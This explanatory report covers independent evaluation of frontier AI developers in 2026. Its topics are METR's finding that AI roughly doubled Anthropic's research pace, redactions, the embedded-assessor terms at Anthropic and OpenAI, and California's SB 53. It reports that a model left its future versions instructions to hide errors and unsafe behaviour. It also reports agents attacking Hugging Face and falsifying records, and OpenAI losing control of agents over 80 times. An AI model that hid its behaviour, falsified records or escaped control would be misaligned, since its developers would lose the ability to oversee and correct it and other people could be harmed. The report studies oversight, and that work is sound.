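The public evidence for the 80 per cent is thin. METR rules out faster growth in training compute. Rodriguez says hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. She points out that the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours on its own. But METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, so the timing is weak evidence that AI started it.

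Staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mostly by assisting them. One researcher said the team had found promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. According to Bot Mutiny, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that it might soon.

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

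### Why METR gave little weight to reports of twelvefold productivity

In informal Slack polls, staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, the figure for Claude Mythos 5 had been half that. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

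Suppose a project needs six days of a researcher's work, followed by six days in which computers run the experiment. If AI makes the researcher 12 times as fast, the first part takes half a day, but the second still takes six. The project now takes 6.5 days instead of 12, so every researcher could truthfully report a twelvefold gain while the company's output less than doubled.

Anthropic's staff could also be wrong about how much AI sped them up. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its earlier experiment, in which software developers felt faster with AI but took 19 per cent longer. Anthropic's staff were using far better models in 2026, so they may well have been faster, though perhaps by less than they thought.

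The amount of code is easier to count, but has a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, cautions in a personal analysis that this increase doesn't mean Anthropic did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of research.

The interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, as METR still says, but they would also be consistent with a much smaller or larger effect.

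### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but it says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. The redacted material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

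Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended them in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that the causes of the acceleration are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give other companies a roadmap for speeding up, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He thinks the decision was right, though Anthropic is still weighing the pros and cons.

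The roadmap argument is serious, since a method that speeds up one company's research would probably help its competitors too. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and outsiders can't tell which reason applied to a given passage. The argument also applies only to publication, since a government body or a second evaluator could read the full report in confidence without helping a competitor. Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should ask for the full report.

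METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal on such an important question. There are some reasons to trust that judgement. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the evidence changed its view. Its conclusion was also less reassuring than what Anthropic had published in August. Rodriguez says the redacted evidence made METR take the finding of a doubling more seriously.

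But METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to combine them. Seeing the material would therefore not give outsiders decisive proof, and other experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same data. METR also notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

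### The August risk report and the warning threshold

METR also used its access to review Anthropic's earlier public statements. The company's second risk report, published on 14 August, covered the period up to 15 July. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before, because its best task-based tests were saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In May, METR (2026) had found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk.

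METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment of research speed, agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But METR thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because a warning threshold is useful only if models cross it before the danger becomes serious.

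METR read a private version of the risk report as well as the public one. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". According to Rodriguez, the public version said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", but METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. Anthropic's wording was accurate but misleading, and only an evaluator with the private figures could have noticed. With data this uncertain, 1.97 can't be distinguished from 2, and a reader of the public version might have imagined a figure closer to 1.3.

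The Opus 5.5 system card, which followed on 22 September, still denied a sustained doubling due to AI. Zvi says the card put the acceleration at 1.5 or more. That is consistent with METR's estimate of about 2, made six weeks later, but it gave readers little reason to think the company might be close to its threshold.

Whether Anthropic has reached the threshold also depends on the words "due to AI". METR's central estimates are that the pace has doubled and that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra speed, so AI alone would have raised the pace from 1 to 1.8. That puts Anthropic slightly short of the threshold if only AI's contribution counts, and at the threshold if every cause counts. AI's contribution alone would double the old pace if the overall acceleration were 2.25, which is well within METR's range. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's safety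 policy, thought the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research by an amount that is hard to determine. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of the pace of its research, where it stands relative to its safety policy, and new safety and security measures.

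Anthropic was also preparing its first public sale of shares. Rodriguez reports that in its latest filing for the sale, Anthropic says it has now crossed the threshold, based on both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. Companies can be sued over misleading statements in such filings, which gives them a reason to be accurate but also to disclose any risk that might later matter. Anthropic says in the filing only that it is evaluating the implications, which under its own plan include security strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers.

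## Evaluators who work inside the company: the terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators have a broader arrangement than METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, which was one project on one question. They work in the developer's offices, on its devices, and can investigate questions in its internal systems. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company under this kind of arrangement, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea, as CNBC (2026) reported. Altman made his own commitment on 12 September, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

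The phrase left the level of access unclear, because only some employees of an AI company may be able to read the training code. CNBC noted that nobody had settled how much the evaluators would see, who would fund them or how they would report. Anthropic gave its answer on 15 October and OpenAI on 16 November.

The table compares three of the resulting agreements. The Anthropic terms come from Reuters and from UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The OpenAI terms come from separate announcements by Apollo Research and Transluce, each describing its own agreement.

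| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception |
| Systems and records | Roughly what Anthropic's risk-assessment teams can use | Material for agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
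| What the developer can hold back | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Information that is technically infeasible to provide, a security risk or intellectual property | Anything beyond the agreed access, unless OpenAI grants a request |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Employees OpenAI has approved | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
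| Publication | No veto over findings | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions | Transluce's own report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential information; Apollo can explain the effect | Non-public information; Transluce can say if this affected its conclusions |

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to the September pledges. Anthropic's staff are supposed to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News. METR can also publish findings that Anthropic dislikes. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, the company could have vetoed the whole review.

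The exclusions could still limit what METR can verify. In its four-company report, METR relied on details of the models' architecture to argue that the models couldn't hide long reasoning from monitors. Reuters reports that architecture will now be off limits to the embedded team, while UA.News describes it as a category that Anthropic can remove from METR's publications. The difference matters because evaluators can use information they aren't allowed to publish, but if they can't see it, they may have to accept Anthropic's word about whether a new model can reason silently.

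Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. The comparison fits the working arrangements better than the legal ones, because bank inspectors have legal authority, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects to the comparison for a different reason. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that six people can't audit a frontier developer, and that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of examined process behind them. He expects the METR team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents while designing its own tests. John Strand of the security company Black Hills Information Security welcomed the agreement and hoped it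 would become standard. Both comments appeared a day after the announcement, before METR could have produced anything under the new terms. Krell's worry is realistic, given that three investigators at OpenAI needed AI readers to get through the records of a single incident. But a small team with broad access can choose where to look, and a developer that doesn't know which records the team will open has a reason to keep all of them in order.

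METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- At the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
- At the third, they have access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to the second tier's.

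SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report under first-tier terms. SecureBio's own standard terms don't let a developer remove unfavourable findings, so the need for approval appears to give it less freedom to publish than it normally asks for. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. For now, readers can expect less from an outside check on Anthropic's biological evidence than from METR's work on loss of control, although both are part of the same programme.

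Anthropic was also working with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting group Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing. It was in talks with others, including Hugging Face.

### Four assessments at OpenAI

OpenAI chose four organisations and named them in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said they would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. These resources include source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training). Each organisation has its own subject and terms.

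#### Apollo Research

Apollo will examine subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Zvi quotes the four claims it will assess:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

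The first claim addresses a problem OpenAI has already seen. During its training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. To check whether training rewards such behaviour, Apollo will be able to see results from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. Where the model's written reasoning is available, Apollo can compare it with the reward the model received, which an evaluator who tests only the finished model can't do. If a model reasons about hiding a mistake and then gets a high reward, training may have taught it to hide mistakes.

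The third claim is harder to establish because it requires showing that something never happened. Apollo's access covers agreed models and periods, so it can directly confirm only that it found no attempt in the records it searched. A broader conclusion would depend on OpenAI's account of the rest, or on an argument that the sample was representative.

#### Transluce

Transluce will assess the alignment tests that OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). If those tests miss misbehaviour, OpenAI may release a model because of misleadingly good results. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff were due to start in early December with access to raw chain of thought, a large number of past transcripts and at least one internal-only model. They can also run some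 of their own tests.

Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to agree to sensible requests and lets readers see the limits of the evidence.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious restriction. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed the same tendency in another such model, it could tell OpenAI but couldn't publish the finding unless the problem also showed up in a released model.

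OpenAI also has to approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at OpenAI, then with executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go to the committee directly, and the committee will receive its full, unredacted findings.

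That lets the evaluators appeal to someone other than the managers whose work they are assessing, and ensures that someone other than those managers will read the findings about unreleased models. The committee, which Transluce calls independent, is part of OpenAI's own structure, so it can't replace an outside regulator or a public report. Transluce's published terms also don't require the committee to act on what it reads.

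#### METR and Goodfire

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. Within that run, it can set its own priorities, query relevant checkpoints, read records of the model's attempts at tasks, and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. METR can also run the model, which it couldn't do in the Hugging Face investigation. This lets it repeat a task with one detail changed to see whether the behaviour changes, and compare earlier and later checkpoints to find out when a misaligned behaviour appeared.

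METR will study only one run, although in October it had proposed a much broader survey of misalignment at a developer. Ideally, evaluators would have the same kind of access to code and infrastructure, including training code and simulation tools, as an employee studying the same questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. It also said it had preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, covering OpenAI's monitoring, but the two had not settled the scope.

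Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it processes text. It will help OpenAI monitor training runs and debug unwanted behaviour. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but in the Frontier Model Forum's terms it is mostly supplementation rather than a fourth independent check.

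### Talking to employees

Documents rarely record everything staff know. An employee can tell an evaluator that a monitor often breaks, that a team ran a test twice and reported the better result, or that the important discussion happened elsewhere. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. By her reading, only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to talk to employees.

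Apollo can talk to employees on a list OpenAI has approved, and can suggest names for it. If somebody who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI has a legitimate reason for this, since an employee might disclose trade secrets unrelated to the assessment. But an employee with a complaint about a manager would have to accept that OpenAI will learn of the contact, and those with the most worrying information may be the least willing to accept that.

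A second rule lets Apollo publish what an employee said in these conversations only if Apollo establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer says that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. If it has no logs for that week, it has to ask OpenAI to attest to the fact. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

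The rule prevents an evaluator from publishing one person's mistake as fact. It also gives the developer a say over the most useful evidence from interviews, which is information missing from the files. The evaluator's right to disclose that OpenAI declined an attestation helps, but readers may still not learn what the employee said.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

These rules drew extra attention because of a dispute that began before OpenAI announced them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

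Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job." He believes he was really fired for spending months warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies sharing any. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety bodies says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material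 before sharing it.

OpenAI responded on 9 October. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI also said that it had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what their letter described, that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it had never fired anyone for raising them. It usually keeps employment matters private, and it did not specify what the three had done.

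The two accounts overlap, because what Korbak and Balesni regard as ordinary cooperation with evaluators may be what OpenAI regards as mishandling information. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule and whether the company wanted a reason to remove them. Neither has published evidence that would settle either point.

Whoever is right, the dismissals may affect what employees tell evaluators. Balesni wrote, according to CNBC, that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't easily tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe. An approved list could help if OpenAI makes clear that the people on it may speak freely about the agreed subjects, but it wouldn't help the rest of the staff.

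### Objections to OpenAI's terms

The three researchers had warned in October that OpenAI might retreat from its promise. According to Zvi, they think it did so with the November terms, and that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. Balesni recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them much more.

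Von Arx pointed out that assessors can't read any of OpenAI's internal Slack. This would matter most for an assessment of the company's conduct. OpenAI has admitted that it missed or failed to act on warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, and messages between staff could show who noticed them and what they did next. Slack also contains a lot of private and irrelevant material, but a developer could reasonably limit searches to certain channels or subjects instead of blocking access entirely.

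Zvi also argues that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessments concern models, tests and monitors, so an evaluator could finish any of them without learning whether the company ran every test its policy requires, or whether an executive overruled the safety staff. That same week California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. Those allegations concern the company as well as its models. METR's agreement with Anthropic does cover the company's practices, which is probably the most important difference between the two programmes.

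Mother Jones goes further and concludes that the assessments aren't truly independent, because OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The criticism is right that OpenAI controls the scope, but it undervalues what the assessors will see, including reward records and training checkpoints from an unreleased model. No evaluator could study these through an API.

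OpenAI defended the programme in a statement to NPR, saying that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to the main safety claims.

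Starting with a few narrow pilots is a sensible way to learn, but the lack of standards doesn't explain why the pilots fall short of Altman's promise. There were no standards in September either, and Anthropic agreed to broader terms than OpenAI, a month earlier. Transluce says its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee, while Apollo calls its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. Zvi thinks the four organisations are good choices and their work is worth having, even though OpenAI has not kept the pledge.

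### Control over publication

Most of the negotiation took place in private. In the week of Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Another said the information a company most wants to protect may also be what an evaluator needs to explain a risk.

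On 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's agreement with METR clearly meets the proposal on openness. According to NDTV, METR said when it began work at Anthropic that its report would describe the scope, access and other limits. Apollo's terms at OpenAI conflict with the proposal on private interviews, at least for employees who aren't on the approved list.

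Timely publication is harder to judge because some delay is reasonable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors in September, which include time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers commonly give companies such a period because an attacker could use a flaw that hasn't been repaired. But if an evaluator discovers that a developer skipped a required test, publication doesn't help attackers, and waiting mainly spares the developer embarrassment. If the finding concerns a model that the developer is about to release, a delay of a few weeks may also mean that the public learns of it too late to matter.

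METR and Redwood Research had accepted tighter terms in a pilot at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. According to Reuters, they found several flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring and had not verified the company's fixes when they published. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and released a broad summary to the public. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions.

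Evaluators who have the right to disclose redactions can tell readers that something is missing and whether it affects their conclusion. Without that right, someone reading a summary that reports three minor problems cannot tell whether the developer removed a fourth. Anthropic's terms also let evaluators argue publicly that a redaction was unjustified, which makes excessive redactions embarrassing for the company. None of these rights gives outsiders the missing evidence, as METR's heavily redacted assessment of research speed showed.

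### Money, selection and future access

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need to be independent "financially and otherwise". He asked whether an auditor that publishes an unfavourable report would stop getting work.

Like METR, Transluce is working without payment. Both still depend on developers for some costs, because the developer usually has to provide the computing power to run a model thousands of times. OpenAI will cover Transluce's computing costs and provide its devices and workspace. This support creates less of a conflict of interest than a fee would, since Transluce can't spend it on anything else, but a developer unhappy with an assessment could reduce it.

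An evaluator that works without fees needs other funders. METR said in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the companies it assesses employ thousands.

Anthropic pays for Faculty's work directly. It said it was doing so because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from governments or a shared pool. With a shared pool, an evaluator's income would no longer depend on satisfying one developer, provided that the developers paying into it didn't also control who received the money. Accenture's position is more complicated than a small non-profit's. A consulting group of its size may also hope to sell a large AI developer other services, or to use the developer's models in work for its own clients, so a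 harsh report could put more than the evaluation contract at risk.

OpenAI, which Goodfire will assess, considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined, according to a report in The Information that Zvi cites. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that recently discussed a sale on that scale also has an interest in staying on good terms with the potential buyer.

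Even an evaluator with no financial ties to the developer needs the developer to select it. Anthropic and OpenAI both select their own evaluators, and OpenAI also approves the individual members of some teams. Developers need this control to keep out people who might steal their secrets, but they can also use it to turn away a known critic. Outsiders may be unable to tell which reason applied.

People also move between developers and evaluators. Former employees of developers, such as METR's founder, who came from OpenAI, know where to look and what to ask. But an evaluator who hopes to be hired by a developer may judge it too leniently, and one who later joins a competitor may bring confidential knowledge. Reuters reported that the companies worry about the second risk. OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols for embedded assessors. A cooling-off period,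 which makes people wait before they move between such jobs, can reduce both risks. But it also makes evaluation a less attractive job in a field where few people have the right skills.

The strongest pressure on evaluators may come from the prospect of another agreement. Anthropic will see SecureBio's review before deciding whether to give it more access. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not finalised the details. METR's second assessment at OpenAI depends on agreement about its scope. In all three cases, the developer can see how the evaluator handles the first job before committing to the second. An evaluator might respond by softening a conclusion or, less visibly, by not pressing for an interview or by setting a high bar for contesting redactions, as METR did in its four-company report.

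## Laws and proposed standards for external evaluation

A law can give evaluators rights that don't depend on a developer's goodwill. By November 2026, the European Commission could demand access to a model and fine a developer that refused. California required large developers to publish how they managed catastrophic risks, but it gave outside evaluators no right to check what was published.

| | EU AI Act | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
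| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covers | General-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk" | Developers that sign its safety chapter | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Outside evaluation | The Commission can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do it | Required, with two exceptions | Optional, but developers must disclose how far outsiders were involved |
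| Access | Through an API or other technical means, including source code | "Appropriate" access | None guaranteed |
| Who sees the result | The Commission | The EU's AI Office, in the developer's report | The public sees summaries; a state office sees summaries about internal use |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own | $1 million per violation |
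| Start | Commission's enforcement powers: 2 August 2026 | August 2025, alongside the Act's first duties for these models | 1 January 2026 |

### The EU's evaluation powers

Under the AI Act, developers must evaluate models with systemic risk and try to make them misbehave, but they can do this themselves. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model if the developer's documents don't settle whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. For a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine for refusing access would be $600 million.

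This power belongs to the Commission and the experts it appoints. An organisation such as METR or SecureBio can't use it on its own initiative.

Developers that sign the code of practice agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test their models. The code leaves "appropriate" access open to interpretation, so Charnock and colleagues proposed their three access levels.

A developer can skip outside evaluation if its new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. The developer makes this comparison itself, largely from its own tests, so if those tests miss a new danger, it may wrongly conclude that it doesn't need an outside evaluator. A developer can also skip outside evaluation if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one, so the shortage of evaluators can exempt it.

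### Disclosure without audits in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires each large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties. When the developer releases a model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though it could meet the latter requirement by stating that none did.

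*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices, and public bodies verify what the developers claim. The report adds that California will need to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. The law creates much more to verify than the state has the means to check.

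SB 53 has a stricter rule on redactions than some evaluators' contracts do. A developer can remove trade secrets and security details from the documents it must publish, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years. METR and Redwood Research had no right to disclose redactions in their summer pilot at OpenAI. SB 53 wouldn't have helped them, because the rule covers only documents that the developer publishes to comply with the law.

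SB 53 also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. That list doesn't include outside evaluators, so an employee who takes the same concern to one can't count on this protection.

The attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), but enforcement depends on someone detecting the violation. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required, though the group said only that OpenAI "didn't appear" to have put them in place. An auditor with access to the company's systems could have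 checked whether the safeguards were there.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification, the state will enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. The advocacy group also points out that the law sets no minimum standard for a developer's framework, so a developer could comply with its framework while promising very little.

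California has considered mandatory audits twice. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required them every year. A draft of SB 53 would also have required annual audits, but only from 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final version of SB 53 left out the audit requirement.

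Governor Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Most California laws take effect on the following 1 January unless they set another date. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* describes the bill as creating a framework for "independent verification organizations", which would assess AI models and their safeguards. This could help developers and the public identify competent evaluators, but the benefit is limited while SB 53 doesn't require developers to use them. Another bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors.

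### Other states and the federal government

Illinois has gone further than California by requiring annual audits from 2028 under SB 315. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Ziosi describes the Illinois and New York laws as frameworks inspired by California's SB 53.

Congress has no equivalent law in force. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still a bill, so it gives evaluators no rights.

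President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. OpenAI says its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire support its commitments under the accord, ITPro reported. Because those commitments are general, OpenAI can cite the four agreements as progress on independent assessment while deciding for itself what each one covers.

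### Why the Hugging Face attack triggered no mandatory report

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official from that office, said the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm, and the attack fit none of those three. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. The third kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

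The fourth kind doesn't require harm, but Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the attack may not qualify. Three conditions have to hold at once:

1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
2. This happened outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.
3. The way it happened showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

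Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before anyone outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR later found that some agents had falsified their records, which makes the first condition easier to meet. The second is arguably met too, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not deception of its own staff. The third is the hardest to meet because, although the agents showed a worrying ability to attack a company without human direction, the damage was far below the scale in the law's definition.

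The law therefore requires a developer to provide details of an incident only if it shows deception or a higher risk, but officials need those details to judge whether it does. Even a mandatory report would have given officials little information. It must give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The public might have learned nothing from it, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests.

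The Illinois and New York laws define a critical safety incident in the same words as SB 53, so changing SB 53 alone would leave the same gap in those states. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or security failures, even if nobody was hurt. They would also give agencies the power to investigate and to update the rules. A broader duty would bring in more trivial reports, but a short notice takes a developer little effort, and an agency could ask for more detail about the events that matter.

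In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It proposed that developers monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could compromise another company's systems. Such monitoring might have caught the attack sooner, but it doesn't give outsiders a way to check whether it works.

### What California's lawsuit could compel

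California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the suit claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and that unsafe testing made the company a public nuisance. These are general laws, so the state can sue over the attack even though its emergency office didn't consider it reportable under SB 53.

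In a civil suit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can penalise a party that refuses. Evaluators have none of these powers. METR had agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its internal investigation, and OpenAI's current assessors can't read its Slack messages. Bonta's lawyers can ask for evidence on all of these subjects. In remarks quoted by the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety failures were no accident and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. His lawyers might be able to prove this with internal messages, but hardly with transcripts of AI agents.

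Legal pressure may already have produced information that the evaluators didn't have. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the office that the company had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. METR's investigation had covered only one incident. But OpenAI reported these cases itself, so the number depends on what the company noticed and how it counted.

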